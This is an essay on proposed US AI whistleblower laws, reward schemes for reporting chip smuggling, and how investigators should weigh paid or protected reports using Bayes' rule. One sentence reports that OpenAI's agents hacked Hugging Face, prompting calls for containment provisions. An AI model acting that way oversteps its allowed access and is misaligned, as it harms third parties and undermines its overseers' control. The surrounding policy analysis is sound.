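In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a dismissal like this is retaliation. Under the bill, an employee would have to show only that a protected report contributed to her dismissal.

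Gitau and colleagues want to go further by presuming retaliation whenever a company acts against an employee within 90 days of a report. The company could rebut the presumption only with evidence. This would help honest employees, who rarely have proof of their employer's motives. It would also make reporting more valuable to people who expect to lose their jobs anyway, the group that lied most in the Hamburg experiments.

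Employees could not waive these rights by contract, and companies could not force them into arbitration, where a private decision-maker hears the case instead of a court. But the bill may not let employees send the best evidence. According to LawAI, a 2016 federal law allows people to disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official only to report a suspected violation of law. An employee reporting a danger that breaks no law might therefore have to describe test results from memory, which would make her report harder to check.

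The bill also doesn't create an office to receive reports or require anyone to investigate them, although LawAI recommends a formal reporting process. A member of Congress who receives an alarming report about a model may have no expert staff who can tell whether the report is accurate.

### The other bills, and where they stand

In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali and colleagues call this the proposal's best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, but Grassley's original bill already covered them.

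The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office, it would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal AI law and give them the same main remedies as Grassley's bill. The summary does not mention reports of dangers that don't violate any law.

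Trahan's office also said the draft would turn leading state whistleblower laws into national standards (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026)). That is doubtful, because California and Illinois protect certain employees who report dangers. For three years, the draft would also have overridden state laws aimed specifically at AI model development. If courts had counted SB 53's whistleblower section among those laws, some employees would have had less protection than they have now.

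In July the two representatives turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations and would override state laws with no end date. Kelley's (2026) *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* reports that one of the bill's sponsors pushed for a committee session in September to amend it after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

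A separate, wide-ranging AI bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu also includes whistleblower protections, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

| | Protects reports of danger that break no law | Pays a reward | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | No | Introduced in May 2025, no vote apparent |
| Defence bill amendment | Yes | No | Proposed in June 2026, no vote apparent |
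| Great American AI Act | Not according to its summary | No | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | No whistleblower channel, according to ARI | No | Introduced in July 2026, no vote apparent |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | No, covers export violations | Yes, 10 to 30% of the fine | Passed the Senate in May 2026, no House vote apparent |

The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), but the House and Senate have not yet agreed on a final text. In early December, lawmakers were still discussing whether to add stricter chip controls. Tiahrt had urged them not to in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), fearing that the controls would harm the American chip industry. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce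 them.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's $2 million

Some supporters of Grassley's bill say it would still leave AI companies three ways to keep people quiet. The best-known case involves two of these methods, silencing agreements and control over equity.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI apologised after press coverage and promised not to enforce such terms. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

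Grassley's bill would only partly help someone in Kokotajlo's position. It would stop OpenAI from using the agreement against an employee who went to a regulator. But Kokotajlo wanted to be free to warn the public, and Bullock and Arnold think the bill would probably not protect disclosures to the media. One argument for this limit is that officials can check an accusation in private before it harms an innocent company. Gitau and colleagues would protect public warnings if official channels had failed or the danger was imminent, much as the EU does.

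The bill also does not forbid companies from asking for these agreements. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in March 2026 that broad agreements deter reports even when no court would enforce them, because employees don't know that. Under an SEC rule, trying to silence whistleblowers is itself a violation, and one company paid an $18 million penalty for it in fiscal 2024. Sayidali and colleagues want the same rule for AI. Such a rule could make reports more accurate as well as more common, because employees who are afraid to discuss their worries outside the company have fewer chances to learn that they are wrong. The AI Whistleblower Initiative runs a service that lets insiders ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information.

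The remedies also may not fully compensate employees for lost equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with that pay, half of it in equity, loses a year's pay and $2 million in vested equity, for a total loss of about $2.56 million. If a court doubled only the cash part of her pay, she would get $557,000, or 22% of her loss. The bill's compensation for other losses might cover the rest. Gitau and colleagues think she could probably recover the vested equity, but there is little case law on equity she has not yet earned. They want the law to mention equity expressly, as do Sayidali and colleagues.

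The third gap is that the bill defines an employer as someone who pays for work, but outside researchers often test models through unpaid partnerships. These testers may have the best evidence that a company reported only its favourable results. A company can punish them by cutting off their access to the model, and double back pay would not compensate them because they were not paid. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

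### How the chip-smuggling reward would work

American export controls bar companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, but smugglers get around them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the controls and can fine violators up to twice the value of the transaction. On 20 May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which would pay people who report violations and copies much of the SEC's whistleblower programme.

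A warehouse manager at an American server distributor might discover that $20 million of servers, sold on paper to a company in Malaysia, went to China. She can report this through an online portal or anonymously, but she can earn an award only if she swears to her account under penalty of perjury. Her information must also be original, meaning it comes from her own knowledge or analysis and BIS does not already have it, and she must volunteer it before an official asks.

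BIS then has 60 days to decide whether the report is credible. If it is, BIS must open a formal investigation. If the investigation ends in the maximum fine of $40 million and the distributor pays, BIS may award her 10 to 30% of it, or $4 million to $12 million.

The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, describes a version in which tipsters could earn a reward only for penalties above $1 million. The text that the Senate passed has no such threshold, so tipsters have one less reason to exaggerate a small violation.

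When BIS sets the percentage, it must consider how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. Because accuracy affects her award, the manager has a reason not to exaggerate even after she has decided to report. If she claimed the shipment was worth $50 million and BIS cut her share from 30% to 10% as a result, the exaggeration would cost her $8 million.

The bill's protection against retaliation excludes anyone who knows that their report is false. It does not require an honest reporter's belief to be reasonable, so it appears to protect even someone who makes a careless mistake. The bill defines a whistleblower as someone who gives information to the Commerce Department. An employee who told only her boss might therefore have no protection, even though he might have settled the matter by showing her the export licence.

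BIS could also ban a person from reporting if it had found several of their earlier reports not credible. The SEC's programme also bans people who file frivolous reports, according to IAPS. But BIS would not have to find that the reports were false or dishonest, so a dock worker who sent several poorly documented tips about a real smuggler could be banned.

BIS may also struggle to meet its 60-day deadline. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) reported that one officer was responsible for inspections across all of South-East Asia and Australasia. BIS's funding has since risen by 23%, according to IAPS.

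Fines from whistleblower cases would go into a new fund, which would pay the awards and the cost of checking tips. Once BIS had paid the awards it owed, it could spend what was left on general enforcement, and would return any unspent money to the Treasury each year. IAPS had warned against this because an agency that keeps the fines has a reason to seek unjust ones. Both the informant and the investigator could then gain from a false report. Grunewald expected ordinary fines to pay for the programme's first year or two, but under the Senate's text only fines from cases that depend on whistleblowers would go into the fund, so BIS would have to start the programme from its existing budget.

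The House received its own version in December 2025. It does not appear to have voted on either version since the Senate acted.

### Why smuggling suits a reward

Chips are physical goods, and moving them leaves evidence that doesn't come from the informant. Grunewald describes three smuggling cases from 2024 involving nearly 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips worth about $230 million. Reporters or researchers had supported these cases with procurement records, warehouse visits and interviews with smugglers. In the example above, BIS could compare the distributor's invoices with shipping records and ask to see the servers in Malaysia. Finding them there would disprove the accusation.

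Outsiders can also produce checkable evidence. The research firm TechInsights took apart a chip from the Chinese company Huawei and found that it appeared to come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Others could check this by taking apart another of the chips. Some people already report smuggling. According to IAPS, an anonymous tip led Singapore to arrest three people in 2025 over servers worth $390 million.

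Exaggeration is also easier to catch in a smuggling tip than in a report about AI safety. No document records how many people a model could kill, but the value of a chip shipment, which limits the fine, is on the invoice.

It is harder to establish what the company knew than where the servers are. BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company without evidence that it knew about the violation, so an informant might be tempted to invent a conversation in which her manager admitted knowing. Confirming that the servers are not in Malaysia would not show whether that conversation took place.

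Such large rewards make accuracy even more important. With the costs in the earlier worked example, inventing a report for a $20 million reward would be profitable on average if just one false report in 500 succeeded. Most people dislike such long odds, which would discourage some false reports, but BIS would have less room for error than an agency that paid $500,000.

Grunewald considers whether people might stage a violation to collect the reward. Conspirators who had to pay the fine themselves would lose money, because it would exceed the reward. An employee could profit by arranging an illegal shipment for which his employer was fined, but Grunewald knows of no such case in comparable programmes. McDaniel's gang did something similar in the 1750s, although a modern investigator would have records that might show who placed the order.

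He is more worried about violators who cannot or will not pay. Many smugglers work through small resellers in Singapore or Malaysia with no American presence. If BIS collected only $1 million from one of them over a $100 million shipment, the informant would get at most $300,000. The honest insider in the worked example loses $400,000 by reporting, so that reward would leave her worse off even if she were certain to succeed.

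### The case for paying AI whistleblowers

Nobody in Congress appears to have proposed a reward for reports about AI safety. Beri and Baker make the fullest argument for one. They studied 30 whistleblowers, chosen at random from lists of notable cases kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. They spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, recording 58 facts from interviews, news reports and academic work.

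Of the 30 whistleblowers in the study, at least 87% had moral motives and 27% had financial ones. Seventeen (57%) clearly suffered retaliation, and up to three more may have, which would raise the share to 67%. Reporting damaged the careers of at least 43%, and four people received death threats.

Beri and Baker argue that AI staff need larger rewards than most whistleblowers because they give up well-paid careers in a small industry where people know each other. They suggest paying more than the SEC's 10 to 30% unless the fines are very large. They base this partly on Givati's finding that the best reward rises with what the whistleblower stands to lose. But Givati also found that the best reward can drop to zero when that loss is very large or false reports succeed too often, and Beri and Baker do not say how close the AI industry is to either limit.

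The main weakness of their evidence, as they acknowledge, is that the sample contains only successful reports. At least 90% of the whistleblowers understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, which is unsurprising since they all turned out to be right. The sample cannot show how many AI employees who only partly understand what they suspect would come forward for $5 million. Nor can it show how many people who stayed silent would have spoken for money, since all 30 people in it spoke up and most had no reward on offer. The retaliation figures are more useful because they show that even people with true and important reports often suffered retaliation, though employers may have reacted unusually harshly because these cases were famous.

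### What a share of the fine would be worth

When a reward is a percentage of a fine, its size depends on the size of the fine. The table applies the SEC's percentages to several fines that existing law allows or that Congress has considered. Only the fine in the last row carries a reward in any of these bills.

| Fine | Reward at 10% | Reward at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53, at the $1 million maximum | $100,000 | $300,000 |
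| Ten violations of SB 53 | $1 million | $3 million |
| Thirty days at $1 million a day, the maximum in the Great American AI Act draft | $3 million | $9 million |
| €15 million under the EU AI Act | €1.5 million | €4.5 million |
| 3% of a €10 billion turnover under the EU AI Act | €30 million | €90 million |
| Twice the value of a $100 million chip shipment | $20 million | $60 million |

The first row would not have persuaded someone in Kokotajlo's position to report for the money. With $2 million at stake and a 50% chance of success, he would have needed a reward of $4 million. If rewards were 30% of fines, that would take 14 violations of SB 53 at the maximum fine. A higher percentage would not solve the problem, because Beri and Baker themselves say a reward must be smaller than the fine. Otherwise, a company and an employee could break the law together and share the profit. Under a rule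 like the SEC's, which requires sanctions of more than $1 million, a whistleblower would earn nothing from a single SB 53 fine, because it cannot exceed that amount.

Rewards set as a share of EU fines could be too large. The AI Act lets the EU fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A reward of 10% of the maximum fine would be at least €1.5 million, and much more for a large developer. With a reward that large, a false report would be worth making even if it had only a tiny chance of success.

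A daily fine would also reward whistleblowers for waiting and exaggerating. In the earlier example from Dublin, a contractor knew that a security alarm had been off for a weekend but reported that it had been off for months. At $1 million a day, her reward would be $200,000 to $600,000 for a weekend and $10 million to $30 million for 100 days. Someone who noticed the fault on the first day could make more by waiting than by reporting it immediately, unless the law reduced rewards for people who delayed.

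### Fixed payments and income replacement

A legislature could separate the reward from the fine by paying a fixed sum for every confirmed violation. The contractor would then gain nothing by reporting a weekend as months. But the whole payment would depend on whether the conduct counted as a violation, so people with borderline cases would have more reason to exaggerate. The engineer whose company stopped after 40 of 100 tests could report this accurately and still be paid if the law clearly treated it as a violation. If the law were unclear, falsely claiming that the company had run no tests might determine whether she was paid.

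Finding one sum that suits everyone is also difficult. A $4 million payment would compensate someone who stood to lose as much equity as Kokotajlo and whose report had a 50% chance of success. It would also attract the fabricator in the worked example unless fewer than about 1% of false reports succeeded. A $300,000 payment would attract far fewer liars, but also few senior engineers.

Income replacement handles this better because it pays people according to what they lose. An engineer who forfeits $2 million in equity gets $2 million, while someone with no equity and a modest salary gets much less. Gitau and colleagues suggest something close to this, where a dismissed employee would receive early the equity she would otherwise have earned over several years. They compare its effect to that of the SEC's rewards. The payment does not grow with the fine or the number of casualties, so it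 gives her no reason to exaggerate either.

How much the scheme encourages false reports depends on when it pays. Suppose it pays two years' salary, and an employee who expects to lose a job paying $300,000 a year invents a report. If he receives the $600,000 only after the authorities confirm a violation, and 2% of false reports succeed, the lie is worth $12,000 on average. That is far less than its cost to him in the worked example, which is roughly $40,000 including the risk of punishment. If he is paid whenever a report looks reasonable, and half of invented reports do, the lie is worth $300,000 on average.

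If a scheme paid only for confirmed reports, an engineer with a true report and a 50% chance of success would recover only half of her losses on average, so the scheme would have to offer her twice her losses to make reporting worthwhile. Someone who made a reasonable mistake would receive nothing and would have to rely on protection from retaliation.

Replacing whistleblowers' lost income would tempt them to exaggerate their losses rather than the violation. Shares in a private AI company have no market price, and employees can often sell them only when the company arranges a sale, so a whistleblower would want to value hers as highly as possible. Using the price from the most recent sale would at least base the value on a figure she had not chosen.

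## How much weight a paid or protected report deserves

Whatever rewards or protections a law offers, an official has to decide how far to believe each report. Suppose an investigator receives a letter alleging that an AI developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run. She cannot tell from the letter whether the allegation is true, but she can estimate how often developers skip such tests, and how likely someone would be to send this letter if the developer had skipped the test and if it had not.

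### From a report to a probability

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines these estimates. It uses odds, meaning the chance of a breach divided by the chance of no breach:

odds after the report = odds before × (chance of such a report if there was a breach ÷ chance of such a report if there was none)

Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of developers skip the test, so the odds that a developer skipped it are 1 to 19 before any report. Without a reward, someone reports 10% of the developers that skipped it and 1% of those that ran it. A report is therefore ten times as likely if the developer skipped the test, which raises the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. The table compares this with two reward schemes.

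| | Chance of a report if there was a breach | Chance if there was none | Probability of a breach after a report | Probability if nobody reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 10% | 1% | 34% | 4.6% |
| Well-filtered reward | 30% | 2% | 44% | 3.6% |
| Poorly filtered reward | 30% | 10% | 14% | 3.9% |

Among 2,000 developers, 100 would skip the test. Without a reward, the investigator would receive 10 true reports and 19 false ones. With the well-filtered reward, she would receive 30 true reports and 38 false ones, so each report would deserve more weight even though false reports had doubled. With the poorly filtered reward, she would receive the same 30 true reports along with 190 false ones.

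The result also depends heavily on how common breaches are. If half of developers skipped the test, a report would raise the probability that the accused developer had skipped it to 91% without a reward and to 75% even with the poorly filtered reward.

Nobody has measured these rates in a real workplace, so an investigator should try a range of them. At the rates Mechtenberg and colleagues found in Hamburg, a report from a weak employee would raise a 5% probability of misconduct only to about 6% if every report brought protection. A report from a strong employee under the fact standard would raise the same 5% to 46%.

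The probability of a breach that an investigator needs depends on what the investigator wants to do. If a check costs $100,000 and finding a breach is worth $1 million, the check is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 10%. A report under the poorly filtered reward has a 14% probability of being right, which is enough to justify the check but not a fine. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, separates the two decisions by letting credible information about dangerous AI work trigger an inspection of the suspected site, where inspectors then look for their own evidence.

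### What silence means

If nobody reports, the probability of a breach falls from 5% to 4.6% without a reward and to 3.6% with the well-filtered reward. Silence is weak evidence against a breach in both cases because most breaches go unreported.

Silence is stronger evidence that no breach occurred when many people would have known about one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues counted 287 people whom OpenAI credited for GPT-4 and 1,254 whom Google credited for Gemini. If 100 people knew of a skipped test and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 63%. If the probability of a breach was 5% beforehand, silence would lower it to about 2%. If only five people knew, silence would lower it to 4.8%.

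Colleagues do not decide independently whether to report, because they have signed the same agreements and fear the same managers, and each may expect someone else to speak. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could limit the secret to a small, loyal group, and that automation could reduce the number of people who need to know it.

One proposal is for inspectors to hold regular private meetings with relevant employees, each the same length, so that the employer cannot tell who made a disclosure. If 90% of breaches came to light in such meetings, continued silence would lower the probability of a breach to about 0.5%. If staff are too frightened to report anything, the investigator learns nothing from their silence, and the company should get no credit for it.

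### When several people complain

Without a reward, two independent reports about the same test would raise the probability to 84%. But if the second person only heard about the problem from the first, the investigator still has one piece of evidence.

*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) considers someone accused of two separate offences, each with an 80% probability of guilt. If a conviction requires 90%, he is acquitted of both, although there is a 96% chance that he committed at least one. It seems natural to convict him on the combined probability.

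In one model with two witnesses, courts can make the witnesses less reliable by combining the probabilities that the defendant is guilty of each charge. When penalties are severe, these courts end up convicting only if both witnesses accuse the defendant, so he commits at most one offence. A witness who saw it then expects no support from the other witness and faces a greater risk of retaliation if her accusation fails, which discourages her from reporting. A witness who saw nothing has more reason to think that the other one did, which makes a false accusation less risky. Judging each charge separately avoids the problem.

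The model assumes that offenders understand and exploit the rule, but a manager rushing to meet a release date probably won't. Its conclusion is still sensible for penalties. Five weak complaints about five different tests are a good reason to inspect a developer, but the investigator should establish which test the developer skipped before seeking a fine.

### How courts treat witnesses who stand to gain

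American courts once excluded some paid witnesses. In 1962 a federal appeals court overturned a conviction because officials had offered an informer $200 to catch one named bootlegger and $100 to catch another. The judges feared the deal could lead him to frame someone or talk an innocent person into a crime.

The same court abandoned this rule 25 years later in *United States v. Cervantes-Pacheco* (Davis 1987). Frank Kelly, a pilot who had been an informer in more than 35 cases, had infiltrated a group smuggling marijuana from Colombia. Officials were to set his fee after judging his performance, and his handler planned to recommend $20,000. The defendants argued that this arrangement disqualified him as a witness.

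Twelve of the 14 judges voted to uphold the convictions. Davis reasoned that courts already let accomplices testify in return for shorter sentences, which give them a stronger reason to lie than a fee does. He held that a jury should decide whether to believe a paid witness, provided that prosecutors do not knowingly use false testimony and that they tell the defence about the payment. Defence lawyers must also be able to question the informant and officials about the payment, and the judge must warn the jury that a paid witness's credibility is suspect.

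Corroboration also helped persuade the court, though it is not on that list. One defendant had admitted nearly everything Kelly said, and other witnesses confirmed much of it. In an earlier case, the court had declined to apply its old rule because other testimony fully supported the informer's account.

Judge Goldberg, dissenting, wrote that "the truth has no marketplace". He believed that Kelly's fee did depend on the outcome and on the quality of his testimony. He also thought that comparing Kelly with accomplices showed only that their deals were a problem too. Judge Rubin voted with the majority but was troubled that prosecutors could use testimony obtained by breaking the ethics rule that bars lawyers from paying a witness a fee that depends on winning.

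Another objection is that federal law makes it a crime to give a witness anything of value for testimony. Niemeyer, a judge on a different appeals court, describes how Macula Anty used this argument to seek a mistrial after a jury had convicted her of dealing cocaine. The trial judge agreed with her, but the appeals court did not.

Excluding a witness treats the testimony as worthless. Under Bayes' rule, that is right only if he would be as likely to accuse an innocent person as a guilty one. Even with the poorly filtered reward, a guilty person is more likely to be accused, so Bayes' rule supports the majority on this point. The best argument for exclusion is that jurors may give such testimony too much weight. Wrongful convictions involving jailhouse informants show how much harm that can do.

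Two more studies add to the mixed evidence on how jurors respond to incentives. In *Juror Perceptions of Incentivized Informant Testimony*, a study of 886 people, participants were less likely to convict when an informant had an incentive, but the size of the incentive (one year or ten years off a 20-year sentence) made no significant difference. In the two experiments in *Secondary confessions, expert testimony, and unreliable testimony*, neither the incentive nor an expert's warning affected the rate of guilty verdicts.

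Disclosure also fails if witnesses deny having a deal. *The truth about snitches* (Neuschatz, DeLoach and colleagues, 2021) reports that most informants in a sample of real trials denied having one.

Statutory rewards are easier to disclose, because anyone can look up the SEC's award range of 10 to 30%. They are also less likely than the 1962 deal to produce a frame-up, since officials do not name a target in advance. But a company often cannot question a whistleblower whose identity the law keeps secret. This secrecy is fair only if the authorities prove the case with other evidence.

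### Claims that records can settle

Reports about AI often mix claims that someone can check now with predictions that nobody can check yet. In June 2026 Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, sued xAI and its parent, SpaceX, alleging that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns about its chatbot, Grok. He is suing under laws that include California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5, according to Sanford Heisler's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026). Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. No court had tested his claims at that point, and he repeated them at a New York City Council hearing in October, according to Kang (2026), in *xAI Safety*.

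Kim alleges that a manager misrepresented a model called Grok Code 1 to avoid testing in the EU, according to TechCrunch's *xAI fired an engineer who raised alarms about Grok safety* (2026). An investigator could compare what the company told officials with its internal description of the model. Kim also says that his supervisor fired him just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. Calendars and emails can establish the timing, but not necessarily why he was fired.

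His broadest claim is a forecast that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, including spreading weapons of mass destruction. TechCrunch notes that Grok has since been criticized for a range of safety problems, which fits his warning but doesn't show that such serious harm was nearly certain.

The obvious way to check a claim that a developer skipped a test is to ask the developer for the full, dated results. Suppose a developer that ran the test can produce them 90% of the time, while one that skipped it can produce a convincing fake 10% of the time. The table shows what the investigator should believe after asking.

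| | After the report alone | If the developer cannot produce the results | If it produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 34% | 83% | 6% |
| Well-filtered reward | 44% | 88% | 8% |
| Poorly filtered reward | 14% | 59% | 2% |

This request changes the probability more than the choice among the three schemes does. It also explains why Baker and colleagues would pay whistleblowers only for allegations that someone can confirm independently.

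The paper describes stronger checks for claims about training runs. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen segments of a run on chips they trust, to see whether the results roughly match what the developer reported. They could also compare a data centre's electricity use with its declared work to look for hidden training. The paper is about agreements between rival states, and much of this technology does not exist yet or has not faced serious attempts to defeat it. Repeating a safety test can show how the model performs, but not whether the developer ran the test in March. For that, the investigator needs a log made at the time, preferably one held by an outside contractor.

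The parties to a dispute may agree on the facts but disagree about the rule. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by breaking its own safety commitments when it released a coding model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Outsiders can compare a company's published commitments with what it does, but if the wording is unclear, more evidence about the release will not show what the company had promised.

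### Forecasts of danger

A sincere expert can be wrong about what a model might do. Suppose safety researchers would raise the alarm about 60% of models that are truly dangerous and 40% of models that only look dangerous. One researcher's alarm would then increase a 5% probability of danger to about 7%. The false alarms are sincere, so penalties for lying and rewards for confirmed reports would not make these judgements more accurate. A reward for a correct forecast might also pay out only after the disaster.

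Investigators can break a whistleblower's forecast into parts. If an employee says that criminals could get around a model's safeguards and use it to kill 60 people, testers can try to get around them this week. Other experts can estimate the number of deaths before they see her figure. Her past forecasts may show whether she tends to overestimate.

A warning that is probably wrong can still deserve attention if the harm it describes is severe. A 7% chance of a mass-casualty attack may deserve more attention than an 80% chance that a company missed a filing deadline.

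### Motives on both sides

A whistleblower's motive affects how much weight a report deserves only if it changes the ratio between the chance of reporting a real breach and the chance of making a false report. If a grudge raises the first from 10% to 20% and the second from 1% to 2%, the report deserves the same weight as before, because the ratio is still 10 to 1.

Financial interests can be harder to see than grudges. Relators in False Claims Act suits include competitors and investor-backed entities set up to bring such cases, according to JD Supra's *False Claims Act Fundamentals*. *The Growth of Litigation Finance in DOJ Whistleblower Suits* (Andrews, 2014) also describes hedge funds taking part. An engineer who has left for a rival AI company may own shares that would rise if her old employer got into trouble. But if she still holds $2 million of her old employer's shares, a damaging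 report could cost her money, so she is less likely to be lying for profit.

Policy goals are more ambiguous. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, announced Kim as its president the week before he sued. The job gives him an interest in drawing attention to AI risks, but someone who sincerely thought xAI was reckless might well take it. Such convictions seem more likely to distort someone's forecasts than to make them invent a document.

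Kim also sued days before SpaceX was due to go public. The timing could have pressured the company to settle, but it also gave the company a strong reason to discredit him. Investigators should judge a company's denial the same way they judge a report. Guilty and innocent companies both deny nearly everything, so a bare denial is almost worthless as evidence. An attack on the reporter's character is little better, as Delta showed when it sent the pilot Karlene Petitt to a psychiatrist. A poor performance review written before the report may help explain why someone would lie, but it cannot show whether the company ran a test.

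### What an investigator should ask

- What does the reporter gain, and from whom? This includes rewards, job protection, lawsuits, shares and future employers. Justice Department lawyers have instructions to ask relators whether an outside funder is involved, who it is, what it has learned about the case and whether it has any control over the lawsuit, according to the legal news service PubKGroup. Investigators should ask for the agreements themselves, since witnesses may deny having a deal.

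- When did she first make the claim, and has it changed? An email from before a bad review or a dismissal cannot be a response to it. Beri and Baker found that at least 67% of their whistleblowers first reported within a year of discovering the problem. Half first reported it inside their organisation, so there may be an early version to find. The other half went straight to outsiders, so the lack of an internal complaint is not a good reason to disbelieve someone.

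- How does she know? The engineer who scheduled a test is a better source than a colleague who heard about it at lunch. Before she sees the company's records, she can write down what they should contain, such as the date of the test and the number of tasks completed. A close match would show that she had real access, though not that everything she alleges is true.

- Which parts can someone check without relying on her? The investigator should list each claim separately, because proof that a company stopped one test early does not prove that an executive ordered it.

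- Did a legal threshold reward overstatement, as SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties might? An office that received many estimates just above 50 and hardly any just below it would have reason to suspect that some people were rounding up.

If the answers don't settle the matter, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps. The investigator can ask the company for an explanation, then inspect the suspicious team or data centre more closely, then demand access to material the company normally keeps confidential. In an extreme case, the authorities could order the company to switch off some of its computers during the inquiry. A 14% probability that a developer skipped a routine test would easily justify asking for an explanation. Switching off computers could cost an innocent company a great deal, so at that probability it would make sense only if the possible harm were severe and waiting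 for the records would be dangerous.
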